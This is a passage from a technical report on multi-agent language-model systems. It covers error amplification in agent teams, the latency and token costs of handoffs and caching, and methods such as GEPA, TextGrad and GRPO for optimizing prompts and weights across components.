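Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central checker, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralized teams. They estimated these figures from the agents' token records. The figures measure how much extra work followed from coordination failures, with the single agent set at 1, rather than the number of wrong answers.

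The paper also defines a simpler ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The independent team failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. For the centralized team, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Checking did matter, since the team without it failed more often, but the difference in failed tasks was far smaller than a factor of 17.

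### When a team should win

Liu and colleagues, whose model of agents voting in a tree appeared earlier, also worked out when such a team beats one agent with the same total budget. They call this advantage budgeted synergy. Their model compares giving one agent more computation with running more agents and combining their votes.

In the model, a single agent's edge over chance on a yes-or-no question is proportional to its budget raised to a power β. If β is 0.25, tripling the budget multiplies the edge by 3^0.25, or about 1.32. If the tripled budget is instead split among three weak agents with independent errors, a majority vote multiplies the edge by about 1.5, as noted earlier, so the team does better.

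The team's advantage is fragile, though. If the three agents act as a single voter half the time because they share blind spots, the multiplier falls to the average of 1 and 1.5, or 1.25, and the single agent does better. If the errors are independent but 5 percent of votes arrive flipped, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and the team does only slightly better. With both problems, the multiplier is about 1.13.

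Liu and colleagues give the general condition as s > β, where s measures how fast the edge grows with the number of agents. In the ideal case here, s is about 0.37 (log 1.5 / log 3). Messages also use part of the budget. In a version of the model where agents average numerical estimates, each agent should ideally use β / (t − β) times as much computation on its own work as on its messages, where t is the counterpart of s. If β is 0.25 and t is 0.5, the two amounts should be equal. If t is only 0.3, each agent should use five times as much on its own work, so the same budget supports fewer, stronger agents.

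The model also suggests why strong agents gain less. When messages are unreliable, repeated voting levels off below perfect accuracy. With groups of three, independent errors and 10 percent of votes flipped, it levels off at about 94 percent, so agents that are right 97 percent of the time on their own would do worse after voting. Liu and colleagues checked their formulas in synthetic simulations, not with real agents. Real tasks are rarely a single yes-or-no question, so the model is better for reasoning about which factors matter than for predicting a particular team's score.

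Separable work suits a team because each agent can add evidence. An agent that only relays what it received can weaken the signal. If each handoff flips 5 percent of votes, it keeps 90 percent of the edge, so five handoffs leave 59 percent of the original edge (0.9^5). A step is worth including only if it adds evidence, for instance by running a test or finding a new document. In Finance Agent, each worker brought back different evidence, while in PlanCraft most handoffs contained things the next agent could already see.

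Teams may also have an advantage on tasks with more text than one context can hold, because a single agent can't see all of it at once. Neither of the large comparisons tests this, because Kim and colleagues' runs averaged a few thousand reasoning tokens and Tran and Kiela's questions were a few lines long. He, Narayan and colleagues provide more relevant evidence: their summarizers scored four points higher than GPT-4o did when it read the full patient records. But in the tests with up to a hundred agents, one model given all the data still did better than the team.

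Being able to check answers easily helps because several attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer. In Tran and Kiela's question-by-question results, the single agent was right on 33 percent of the questions, the sequential team on 29 percent, and at least one of them on 39 percent. Someone who could recognise a right answer on sight could therefore reach 39 percent by running both systems. On multi-hop questions, nobody can recognise right answers that easily, and a judge built from the same model often picks the wrong candidate.

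Kim and colleagues found that checking worked best on Finance Agent, where the outputs were structured numbers. Teams that checked their work there cut factual errors by 31.4 percent. They also cite earlier work in which five agents reached 89 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But teams don't always have an advantage when work is easy to check. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents could run a repository's tests, yet all four teams did slightly worse than one agent that could run the same tests.

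## How much time and how many tokens do the interfaces add?

Comparing a team with a single agent on the same token budget doesn't account for the time that handoffs take. Handoffs between language models can add delay at four points. The sender writes the message one token at a time. The message crosses a network and waits for a free machine. The receiver reads the message, along with the rest of its context, before it writes its first word. If several workers run at once, the component that combines their results waits for the slowest.

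### Writing and reading a message

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates how long one agent's call takes by adding the wait for the first token, the number of tokens written divided by the writing speed, and the time its tools take. The wait for the first token normally includes queueing and reading the input. Writing is much slower than reading because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to produce new ones in order.

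Suppose a planner writes a 600-token message at 50 tokens a second, and the receiver reads 20,000 tokens, including the message, at 5,000 a second. Writing takes 12 seconds and reading 4, so five handoffs in a row take 80 seconds, not counting network delays. These figures are illustrative, but the writing speed is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured median speeds for two coding agents, including the wait for the first token, of 46.8 tokens a second in Claude Code and 33.9 in Codex.

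*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) timed handoffs between two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. A copy that read all the paragraphs needed for a question started answering after 18 milliseconds. When each copy had half the paragraphs and one wrote the other a message, the wait was 250 milliseconds with messages of up to 50 tokens and 410 milliseconds with messages of up to 200. The messages slightly improved the answers, but the wait was 14 to 23 times as long.

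### Reusing text the model has already read

Much of what a receiver reads may be text that the same model has read before. As a transformer reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, that later tokens use to refer back to it. These depend only on that token and the ones before it. In prompt caching, the provider stores the keys and values from one request in a KV cache and reuses them for a later request that begins with identical text. If one word near the start changes, the stored keys and values for everything after it can't be reused.

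If 18,000 of the receiver's 20,000 tokens are cached, reading takes 0.4 seconds per handoff instead of 4, and the five handoffs take 62 seconds instead of 80. Writing accounts for 60 of those 62 seconds. Shortening each message to 150 tokens would save 45 seconds, compared with at most 20 from caching.

Text in the cache still slows the model a little, because the model has to refer back to all of it for every new token. In Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the wait for the first token rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds as the context grew from 12,000 to 185,000 tokens. Writing speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens a second.

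Caching also lowers the price. In Zhu and colleagues' list of mid-2026 prices, a million tokens of input to recent Claude Opus models cost $5. Storing them for five minutes cost $6.25, and reading them back cost $0.50. Storing a million-token text and reading it back once therefore cost $6.75, compared with $10 for processing it twice without caching.

Zhu and colleagues collected 357,161 steps from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, where a step is one model call and any tool calls it makes. The median step read about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Even at a tenth of the normal price, cached tokens made up 59.5 percent of the estimated cost, while the tokens the model wrote made up 11.2 percent.

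Providers don't keep caches for long. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, analysed 35,037 sessions of a coding agent whose cache expired after five minutes. At least one cache expired in 59.4 percent of sessions, and rebuilding expired caches accounted for 31.5 percent of total cost. In Zhu and colleagues' data, avoiding cache losses while people were thinking would have saved at most 12.8 percent.

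Requiring an engineer to approve each plan can therefore increase token costs as well as take up the engineer's time. At the Opus prices, if a planner has a context of 120,000 tokens, reading it again costs 6 cents when the engineer replies within five minutes, but storing it again costs 75 cents when the engineer takes ten.

Adding agents to a busy server can also slow all of them down, because their caches may no longer fit in memory. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a server with two graphics processors. With 15 agents working at once on command-line tasks, 99 percent of the input was already in the cache, and each agent wrote about 30 tokens a second. With 20 agents, the caches no longer fitted in memory, so only 17 percent of the input was there, and each agent slowed to 17 tokens a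 second.

### Sharing a cache between agents

Two agents that run on the same model can share a cache if their contexts begin with the same text. The planner and executor in the bug-report example both read 5,000 tokens of code. If both prompts put the code before the role instructions, the executor can reuse the planner's cache for the code. If the prompts instead start with "You are the planner" and "You are the executor", the executor can reuse almost nothing.

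In measurements by Chang and colleagues, applications that kept a fixed opening and only added text at the end, such as Claude Code, reused up to 99 percent of their input. A research application that rearranged its context at each turn reused 1 percent or less.

Models with different weights compute different keys and values for the same text, so using one model's cache unchanged in another damages the output. *DroidSpeak* (2026) reduces this damage for models with the same architecture, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base model, by having the receiving model recompute a few layers of the cache and reuse the rest. The paper reports that the receiving model read its input about 3.1 times as fast, with negligible loss of quality, and that a server could handle up to four times as much work.

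In the five-handoff example, a speedup of that size would cut the reading time from 4 seconds to 1.3 but leave the 12 seconds of writing unchanged. It would help most when the shared context is long and the messages are short.

*ICaRus* avoids the mismatch by designing specialised models to share one cache. Training changes only the part of each model that predicts the next token and leaves the part that produces the cache fixed. In tests with several agents, the delay before the slowest 5 percent of responses began was up to 11.1 times shorter than without sharing.

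### Tool definitions and results

Each tool also adds an interface, and the model has to read about a tool before it can use it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, most programs that use the protocol load every tool's definition into the context at the start. An agent connected to thousands of tools may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens before reading the user's request.

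Tool results add more tokens. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. The model reads the transcript as the result of the first tool call, then writes it out again as the input to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes.

Anthropic suggests that the agent write a short program that calls the tools. The agent then opens only the definitions it needs, and the transcript passes from one tool to the other without entering the model's context. In Anthropic's example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The analyst firm AIMultiple tested the approach in *Code execution with MCP* and found a proportionally smaller saving, from 775,000 tokens to 175,000, although the model wrote 2.2 times as many tokens because it had to write the programs.

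The price probably falls by less than the number of tokens. Definitions at the start of a context rarely change, so they are easy to cache, and rereading them from the cache costs a tenth of the usual price. They still take up space in the context. Anthropic also warns that running programs written by an agent requires a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring.

A program that filters results can also lose information. Anthropic describes an agent that sees five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. If the filter is wrong, the row that matters may never reach the model. But the agent can run another search, unlike the executor with its five-line plan.

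In long sessions, accumulated history outgrows the instructions and tool descriptions in the model's input. In one session that Chang and colleagues traced, instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7 percent of the first input. At step 261, the model read 166,721 tokens and wrote 151, and most of what it read was earlier reasoning, tool calls and results.

When a context gets too long, the software asks the model to replace it with a summary. This is a handoff from the agent to itself, and the model can leave out a payroll warning as easily as a planner can. Summaries took an average of 156 seconds in Chang and colleagues' traces.

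### When parallel work repays its handoffs

Suppose one agent needs 600 seconds for a job. It must do 200 seconds of the work in order, but could divide the other 400 among several workers. By Amdahl's law, the team can be at most three times as fast as the single agent, because the 200 seconds always remain.

Handoffs lower that limit. At the speeds used earlier, a coordinator needs 48 seconds to write 600-token assignments for four workers. The workers run in parallel, taking 4 seconds to read their assignments, 100 seconds to do the work, and 12 seconds to write their reports. The coordinator then reads the reports and its context in 4 seconds. The handoffs add 68 seconds, which lengthens the job from 300 to 368 seconds. Four workers are then about 1.6 times as fast as one agent, rather than twice as fast.

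With *n* workers, the job takes 200 + 400/*n* + 12*n* + 20 seconds. Six workers are fastest, at 359 seconds, and eight take 366. Four workers save time only if the divisible part of the job takes longer than about 91 seconds, since they save three quarters of it and add 68 seconds.

This calculation assumes that all workers finish at the same time. *SPORK* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, half of all tool calls finished within 1.19 seconds but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. If each of four workers makes one such call and the delays are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one takes 70 seconds or more. With ten workers, the chance is 40 percent.

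According to the same paper, only 15 to 25 percent of tool calls in two sets of tasks could run at the same time as the call before. In one of those sets, GAIA, tools took 19 percent of the agent's time. If the calls were equally long, overlapping every call that could overlap would save at most about 5 percent of the total time.

### Where agents spend their time

Studies differ on whether agents spend more time waiting for models or for tools. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the model took 71 to 98 percent of the time. In Zhu and colleagues' records of real use, tools took about 60 percent of the time spent answering a request. The 4 percent of those tool calls that lasted over a minute accounted for 85 percent of tool time.

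Other studies also measure time spent outside the models and tools. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took 13 to 48 percent of the time, and that the harness, the program that manages the model's context and runs its tools, took up to 9 percent. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48 percent of the time on coding tasks.

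The results conflict even for agents that operate a desktop computer. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls took most of the time, while Chang and colleagues found that the desktop took more than 70 percent of it. Model speed may explain the difference. When Chang and colleagues served one request at a time, the model took 7 milliseconds per token and the desktop was the bottleneck. When they processed four requests together, the model slowed to 30 milliseconds per token and became the bottleneck.

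Time spent running a tool isn't necessarily overhead, since a five-minute test suite takes five minutes whether an agent or a person starts it. Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring the time the interface adds by comparing how long Codex waited for each tool with how long the tool ran. Of the 418 hours Codex spent waiting, about 78 (18.6 percent) were not spent running the tools. That time may have included permission checks and starting the command line. The median gap between waiting time and running time was only 0.13 seconds, but one in a hundred lasted 10 seconds or more, possibly because a person had to approve the command.

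Network delay also depends on where the components run. Chang and colleagues tested a system that searches documents before answering questions. Moving data between its components took almost no time when they all ran on one machine, but it took 67.5 percent of the total time when they ran on separate machines and received ten requests at once.

### What faster hardware leaves behind

Faster processors shorten both writing and reading, which makes delays in the surrounding software more noticeable. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that OpenAI's earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens a second, slowly enough to hide the time its servers spent checking and preparing each request. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, running on specialised chips, was meant to write over 1,000 tokens a second, and users then noticed themselves waiting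 for the surrounding software.

Suppose software takes half a second per step and the model writes 214 tokens, the median in Zhu and colleagues' data. At 65 tokens a second, the software accounts for 13 percent of the step's time. At 1,000 tokens a second, it accounts for 70 percent, and the step is only about five times as fast even though the model is fifteen times as fast.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI's servers processed the whole conversation again for every request. Its engineers instead kept a connection open and sent only what was new. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* reports that this made runs with at least 20 tool calls up to 40 percent faster from start to finish. These are the company's own measurements, but they show that better software can remove some of the overhead that faster chips expose.

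Neither kind of improvement removes sequential dependence. An executor can't carry out a plan until the planner has made it, and a faster model doesn't make a website respond or an engineer approve a plan any sooner. In Zhu and colleagues' records, people accounted for 92.3 percent of the time that sessions were open, though some of that time came from sessions left open overnight.

Better hardware makes duplicated reading faster and cheaper, but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Whether splitting the work adds tokens overall depends on how long the work lasts. In the bug-report example, the handoff added 5,600 tokens before the first edit, equivalent to 6,800 fresh input tokens at the Opus prices, where written tokens cost five times as much as fresh input. But in each later round, the executor rereads a 300-token plan instead of an 8,000-token report. Even if both are cached, this saves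 the equivalent of 770 fresh tokens per round, so the total savings exceed the handoff's 6,800 in the ninth round. Over fifty rounds, the split saves far more than it adds, if the plan contains everything the executor needs.

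## Can components be improved together without gradients?

Written messages block gradients, but developers can still run the whole system, score its final output and keep the changes that raise the score. In the bug-report example, the score could be whether the repaired program passes all its tests, including payroll's. Developers can change the instructions or worked examples (called demonstrations) in each component's prompt, or the weights, which are a model's adjustable numbers. Credit assignment remains difficult, because a failed payroll test doesn't show whether to change the planner or the executor.

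A rollout is one run of the whole system and the score it receives. Rollouts can be slow and expensive, so researchers compare methods by the number of rollouts they use as well as by the final score.

### Searching over instructions and examples

DSPy is an open-source framework in which a developer declares each component's inputs and outputs, such as a bug report and a plan, and leaves the prompt wording to an optimizer. One of its main optimizers is MIPROv2, which Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*. MIPROv2 first runs the system on training tasks and collects the successful runs. Each component's inputs and outputs from those runs become its demonstrations, so a successful bug fix supplies an example plan even though nobody graded the plan. A language model then proposes alternative instructions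 for each component, and MIPROv2 searches for the combination of instructions and demonstrations with the best final score.

If each component has 18 possible instructions and 18 possible sets of demonstrations, it has 324 possible prompts, and two components have 104,976 combinations. MIPROv2 can't try them all, so it uses Bayesian optimization. After each trial, it updates its estimates of which choices go with high scores and uses those estimates to pick the next combination.

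Because MIPROv2 scores combinations, it can find a planner prompt that suits a particular executor prompt. But it learns only from scores, so it may need many rollouts to favour plans that repeat warnings, whereas a person could work out that plans should repeat them by reading one failed run. A run that succeeds by luck can also supply a bad demonstration, such as a plan that left out a warning that happened not to matter.

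### Criticism in place of gradients

TextGrad, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and Trace, by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues, use language models to explain failures and pass the explanations back through the system. The procedure imitates the chain rule. In the bug-report example, it could go like this:

1. A language model reads the edit and the failed test, and writes that the edit should have left the date reader alone.
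2. A second request turns this into criticism of the plan, which should have included the engineer's warning.
3. A third request turns that into criticism of the planner's prompt, which never mentioned warnings.
4. A final request rewrites the prompt, perhaps adding "List any code that the report says not to change."

The criticism is called a textual gradient. Unlike a numerical gradient, it doesn't guarantee that a small enough step will lower the error.

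In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether written criticism behaves like a gradient. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs, they gave the optimizer wrong answers to learn from. Real gradients would have pushed the model towards those answers, but even after 100 steps the model had not learned them, and test accuracy did not fall significantly.

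Removing the answers altogether caused a significant drop only on the logic puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without being checked on separate validation tasks. Melcer and colleagues also replaced the chain of requests with a single request to rewrite the prompt. The chain did significantly better in only one of six comparisons, again on the logic puzzles.

They suggest that the criticism mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or answering in the right format, and rarely anything specific to one question. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles told the model that every puzzle has a definite answer. This is false, but it raised the score because the model had been giving up and answering "unknown" too often. The instruction came from a critic model that had misjudged a puzzle.

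These experiments used one model. Each comparison had 30 runs per setting without validation, enough to detect most large effects, but only five with validation, too few to detect most effects, even large ones. The experiments also optimized the prompt of a single component, so they don't test whether criticism stays intact when passed from one component to another. On some tasks, criticism did beat simply asking a model to improve the prompt, so the method may be useful even if its metaphor is wrong.

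### Feedback in long chains

Criticism can lose information as it passes back through several components, just as a plan can. Chen, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), using a four-part pipeline that analyses a programming problem, writes code, writes tests and refines the code. They lengthened the pipeline in steps to 20 components by adding stages that reformat the code or improve its documentation without changing what the code does.

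With TextGrad, each component added its own comments to the feedback it received. The feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens in the shortest pipeline to over 32,000 in the longest, roughly doubling with every four components. When a model summarized the feedback to keep it short, it became vague. An instruction to fix a specific undefined variable turned into advice to improve code quality. The share of components whose output improved after an update fell from 36 percent to 5 percent.

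The added stages were cosmetic, so there may have been little in them to improve. That can't explain the whole drop, because the researchers' own method fell only from 37 to 33 percent on the same pipelines. They also offer a model that assumes each rewriting keeps a fixed fraction of the useful information. Under that assumption, the losses multiply from one component to the next, so even fairly careful summaries can fail in a long chain.

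Textual Equilibrium Propagation avoids passing criticism between components. In the first phase, a critic for each component scores that component's output against a written rubric, and the component's settings change until the scores settle. In the second phase, the method makes small edits to the prompts, guided by the final task, and keeps only those that don't lower the score on validation tasks.

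Both phases matter. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the full method scored 48.7 on F1, compared with 33.9 for a pipeline with no optimization and 22.3 for the method without its second phase. Improving each component by its own standard made the system worse, as it did with the distance estimates used by the car detectors.

TextGrad scored only 24.9 on the same test, but it has done better elsewhere. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran it on a HotpotQA program of similar length with a different model, and accuracy rose from 38.0 to 62.3 percent. Results for textual feedback seem to depend heavily on the model, the program and the details of the feedback. *TextResNet* (2026) proposes another remedy, which labels each piece of feedback with the component it concerns, so that the model rewriting one prompt can ignore criticism of the others.

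### Evolving prompts from records of failure

GEPA, short for genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for the system. It begins by scoring the original prompts on every validation task, then repeats these steps until it has used its budget of rollouts:

1. For each validation task, find the candidates with the best score. Discard any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one.
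2. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random, favouring those that are best on more tasks.
3. Choose one component, taking the components in turn.
4. Run the candidate on three training tasks, recording what the chosen component read and wrote and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message.
5. Give these records and the component's current prompt to a language model, and have it write a new prompt.
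6. Run the same three tasks with the new prompt, and discard it unless the average score improves.
7. Score the surviving candidate on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Suppose candidate A solves the first two of three validation tasks, B solves only the third and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does, then picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. A search that always revised the best candidate would never develop B, although only B solves the third task. Agrawal and colleagues found that on four of their tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate.

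GEPA's prompts can repair an interface by specifying what the next component needs. In the HotpotQA program, one component reads a summary of the first search and writes a query for the second. Its original prompt only named its inputs and output. The optimized prompt instructed it to query for documents the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives a parish's population but the question is about the wider region, the component should search for the region.

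Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
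| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (hiding private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO outperformed GEPA on only one task, which was one of the two maths tasks that involve a single model call. On the four tasks with several components, GEPA gained an average of 12.4 points and GRPO gained 2.3.

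GEPA also received more information than GRPO, so that gap doesn't show that learning from language works better than reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the documents the system still had to find after each search, whereas GRPO received only a score. GRPO's training was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In their main comparison, they trained only a small set of added weights, though they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

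The table also gives no margins of error, and later results suggest they are wide. When Bohe Chen (2026) reran most of these methods in *Simplicity Goes Far*, the same model with the original prompts scored 47.3 on AIME, compared with 27.3 in the table. That 20-point difference is almost twice the largest gain in the AIME row.

Chen mainly wanted to test how much GEPA gains from analyzing failures. The control method shows a language model a few random training examples, has it write a new prompt, scores that prompt on a sample of validation tasks and keeps the best prompt found. It does not analyze why runs failed. With GPT-4.1 mini, the control and GEPA both averaged 61.1 over the six tasks, but the control used an average of 1,761 rollouts and GEPA used 3,936.

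GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench, while the control led by 5.0 on HoVer and 4.0 on PUPA. These are single runs, and the control won on HoVer only after Chen raised its budget from 620 rollouts to 7,068. A larger budget also cut GEPA's lead on HotpotQA to 1.3 points. Melcer and colleagues similarly found that, on the logic puzzles, choosing among five new prompts at each step helped significantly, while checking a single new prompt didn't. Much of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from trying many prompts and keeping the best.

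Selecting the best of many prompts also inflates validation scores. On IFBench, the control's chosen prompt scored 96.7 on validation and 51.5 on the test, although part of this gap arises because the test uses kinds of instruction absent from the training data. With a small budget, an optimizer may return the original prompt unchanged. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that this happened in 15 of 21 GEPA runs with 250 calls, and in 5 percent of runs with 1,000 calls.

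GEPA's prompts seem to carry over to other models. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts with Qwen3 and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini, which gained 9.0 points on average. Optimizing for GPT-4.1 mini directly gained 12.2. A developer who replaces a model may keep much of the improvement.

### Training the weights on a shared reward

Reinforcement learning can adjust weights even when the score has no derivative. It relies on the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. The expected score is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its score. When a weight changes, the rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm. So:

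gradient of the expected score = average over runs of (score × gradient of log p(run))

Developers can estimate the right-hand side by sampling runs. Suppose the planner includes the payroll warning with a probability of 0.2, and the repair succeeds exactly when the warning is included. The expected score equals that probability, so the true gradient is 1. In a run with the warning, the score is 1 and the logarithm of the probability changes at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5, which gives an estimate of 5. In a run without it, the score and the estimate are both 0. The average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which matches the true gradient.

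The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of each word the planner and executor write and each result the tools return. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The tools' terms don't depend on the models' weights, so they disappear from the gradient. The method can therefore train both models even when the run includes a written plan and a test suite.

The estimates are noisy, however, and the noise grows with the number of choices in a run. Suppose a system makes *n* independent choices, each right half the time, and its score is the number it gets right. Subtracting the average score from each result reduces the noise without changing the average estimate. The estimate for each choice then still averages 1, the true gradient, but its variance is *n* − 1. With 101 choices, the standard deviation is 10, because the other 100 choices also move the score. Even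 the average of 100 runs would have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gradient. A planner and an executor may together write thousands of tokens, each of which is a choice.

GRPO reduces the noise by running each task several times and comparing the results. If four runs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, it subtracts the mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, so training makes the words in the first and last runs more likely and those in the other two less likely. This removes the effect of task difficulty, but a good plan can still lose credit when the executor carries it out badly.

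Ziems and colleagues extended GRPO to programs with several model calls. They ran each task 12 times, grouped corresponding calls, such as the second search query in each attempt, and gave every call the final score of its attempt. They tested this on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories (Banking77, with one component), protecting private details in requests to an outside model (PAPILLON, with two), and finding evidence for claims over four rounds of search (HoVer). They also tried optimizing the prompts first and then the weights, a strategy called BetterTogether from an earlier paper by Dilara Soylu and colleagues. Each reported score is the average of three runs.

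| Method | Banking77, Llama | Banking77, Qwen | PAPILLON, Llama | PAPILLON, Qwen | HoVer, Llama | HoVer, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 58.4 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 59.4 | 65.9 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 63.7 | 64.9 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2, then GRPO | 63.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 73.4 |

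The combination had the highest average, but it tied with GRPO alone in one column and did worse in another. On PAPILLON, its margins of error were 4 to 5 points, wider than its lead.

Starting with better prompts probably helps because reinforcement learning needs some successful runs to learn from. On HoVer, GRPO alone raised Llama's score by 0.7 points, while optimizing the prompts first and then running GRPO raised it by 8.8. Prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 18.7 hours on two for GRPO.

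GRPO did much better in Ziems and colleagues' study than in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, although both used the same software for programs with several components. On HoVer with Qwen3, it gained 10.4 points in the first study and 3.3 in the second. Ziems and colleagues used a different version of the program and 36,000 rollouts, 50% more than Agrawal and colleagues. Their score rose further, from 71.0 to 75.3, when they changed the reward scheme to group runs rather than calls and also changed the training formula and some settings.

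The original BetterTogether trained the weights by imitating successful runs, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this method with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. The task is very narrow, but the result suggests that the original BetterTogether results understate how much training the weights can help.

GRPO also changed the information passed between components. One HoVer claim stated that the Manning Field was named after the American football player Eli Manning. With the original prompts and with MIPROv2, the note-taking component recorded this as a fact, although no search result had confirmed it. After GRPO, it noted that the search results didn't mention any such field, so the component writing the next query could identify what was still missing. Ziems and colleagues chose this case by hand to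 illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often the change occurred.

### Learning to work with fixed tools

In the HoVer program, GRPO trained the model to use a fixed search engine. For a claim about a television series, the original system searched with a full question and found none of the three relevant documents. After GRPO, it searched with a string of names and found all three. This search engine handles such strings better, and the model learned to use them without being told to.

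Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) works on the same principle, using reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason and search. In such systems, a single model usually writes every query and reads every result in one growing context, so there is no second model to misread its notes. Only the model adapts, however. It can learn to avoid a search engine's weaknesses but can't make the search engine index a missing document.

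Improving components one at a time has a similar limit. GEPA rewrites one prompt per step and rejects the change unless it helps by itself. If a new planner prompt marks code that the executor mustn't touch, but the executor's prompt doesn't explain the marks, the change may bring no improvement, and GEPA would then discard it. The two controllers in Witsenhausen's counterexample get stuck in the same way when they are optimized in turn. MIPROv2 can try two new prompts together, and GRPO samples variations from all components at once, but both methods need more rollouts to learn from these joint changes.

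### How much of the gap do these methods close?

None of these studies measures how close the methods come to full joint training. Doing so would require training the same components on the same data, once with gradients flowing through the interface and once without. Ziems and colleagues provide a partial measure. Prompt optimization alone gained 3.7 points, about half of the 7.1 gained by combining it with GRPO, and GRPO alone gained 4.9. But the combination is only the best result found so far, and gradients through the interface might do better.

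Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), whose lead authors include Lakshya Agrawal, first author of the GEPA paper, state in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights. They trained with reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps, three times as many as in the GEPA comparison, which may explain why reinforcement learning looks stronger here. They also tested alternating it with GEPA throughout training. Curves fitted to the results predict that the alternation would level off at 47.4 percent on predicting program outputs, compared with 43.0 percent for reinforcement learning alone. On a hard version of HoVer, the predicted ceilings are 25.0 and 17.3 percent. These ceilings are extrapolated past the end of the training runs, and the experiments combine one model with its prompts, not several separate models.

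The other experiments have a similar limitation. Agrawal and colleagues used the same model for every component they optimized, and Ziems and colleagues trained one set of weights that all the components shared. A planner and an executor from different companies, with different weights and training data, would be a harder test. If either were available only through an API that doesn't allow weight training, the developers could still change its prompts.

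Prompt optimization also does not change the program's structure. *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimizer that starts with prompts but may rearrange the components if prompts seem insufficient. *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026) treats the whole program as editable code and can develop different programs for different kinds of request. For the company with the payroll bug, better prompts could get the planner to copy every warning, but letting the executor look up comment seventeen would require changing the program.

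## Can components pass internal states instead of text?

Rewriting a planner's prompt can improve its plans, but the executor still receives only text. In the earlier example, the planner gave "reader" a probability of 60 percent and "exporter" 40 percent, but only one word reached the executor. The numbers behind both probabilities are still in memory, so software could copy them to the executor.

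Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, call this latent communication. A latent message is made of a model's internal numbers, and methods differ in which numbers they send:

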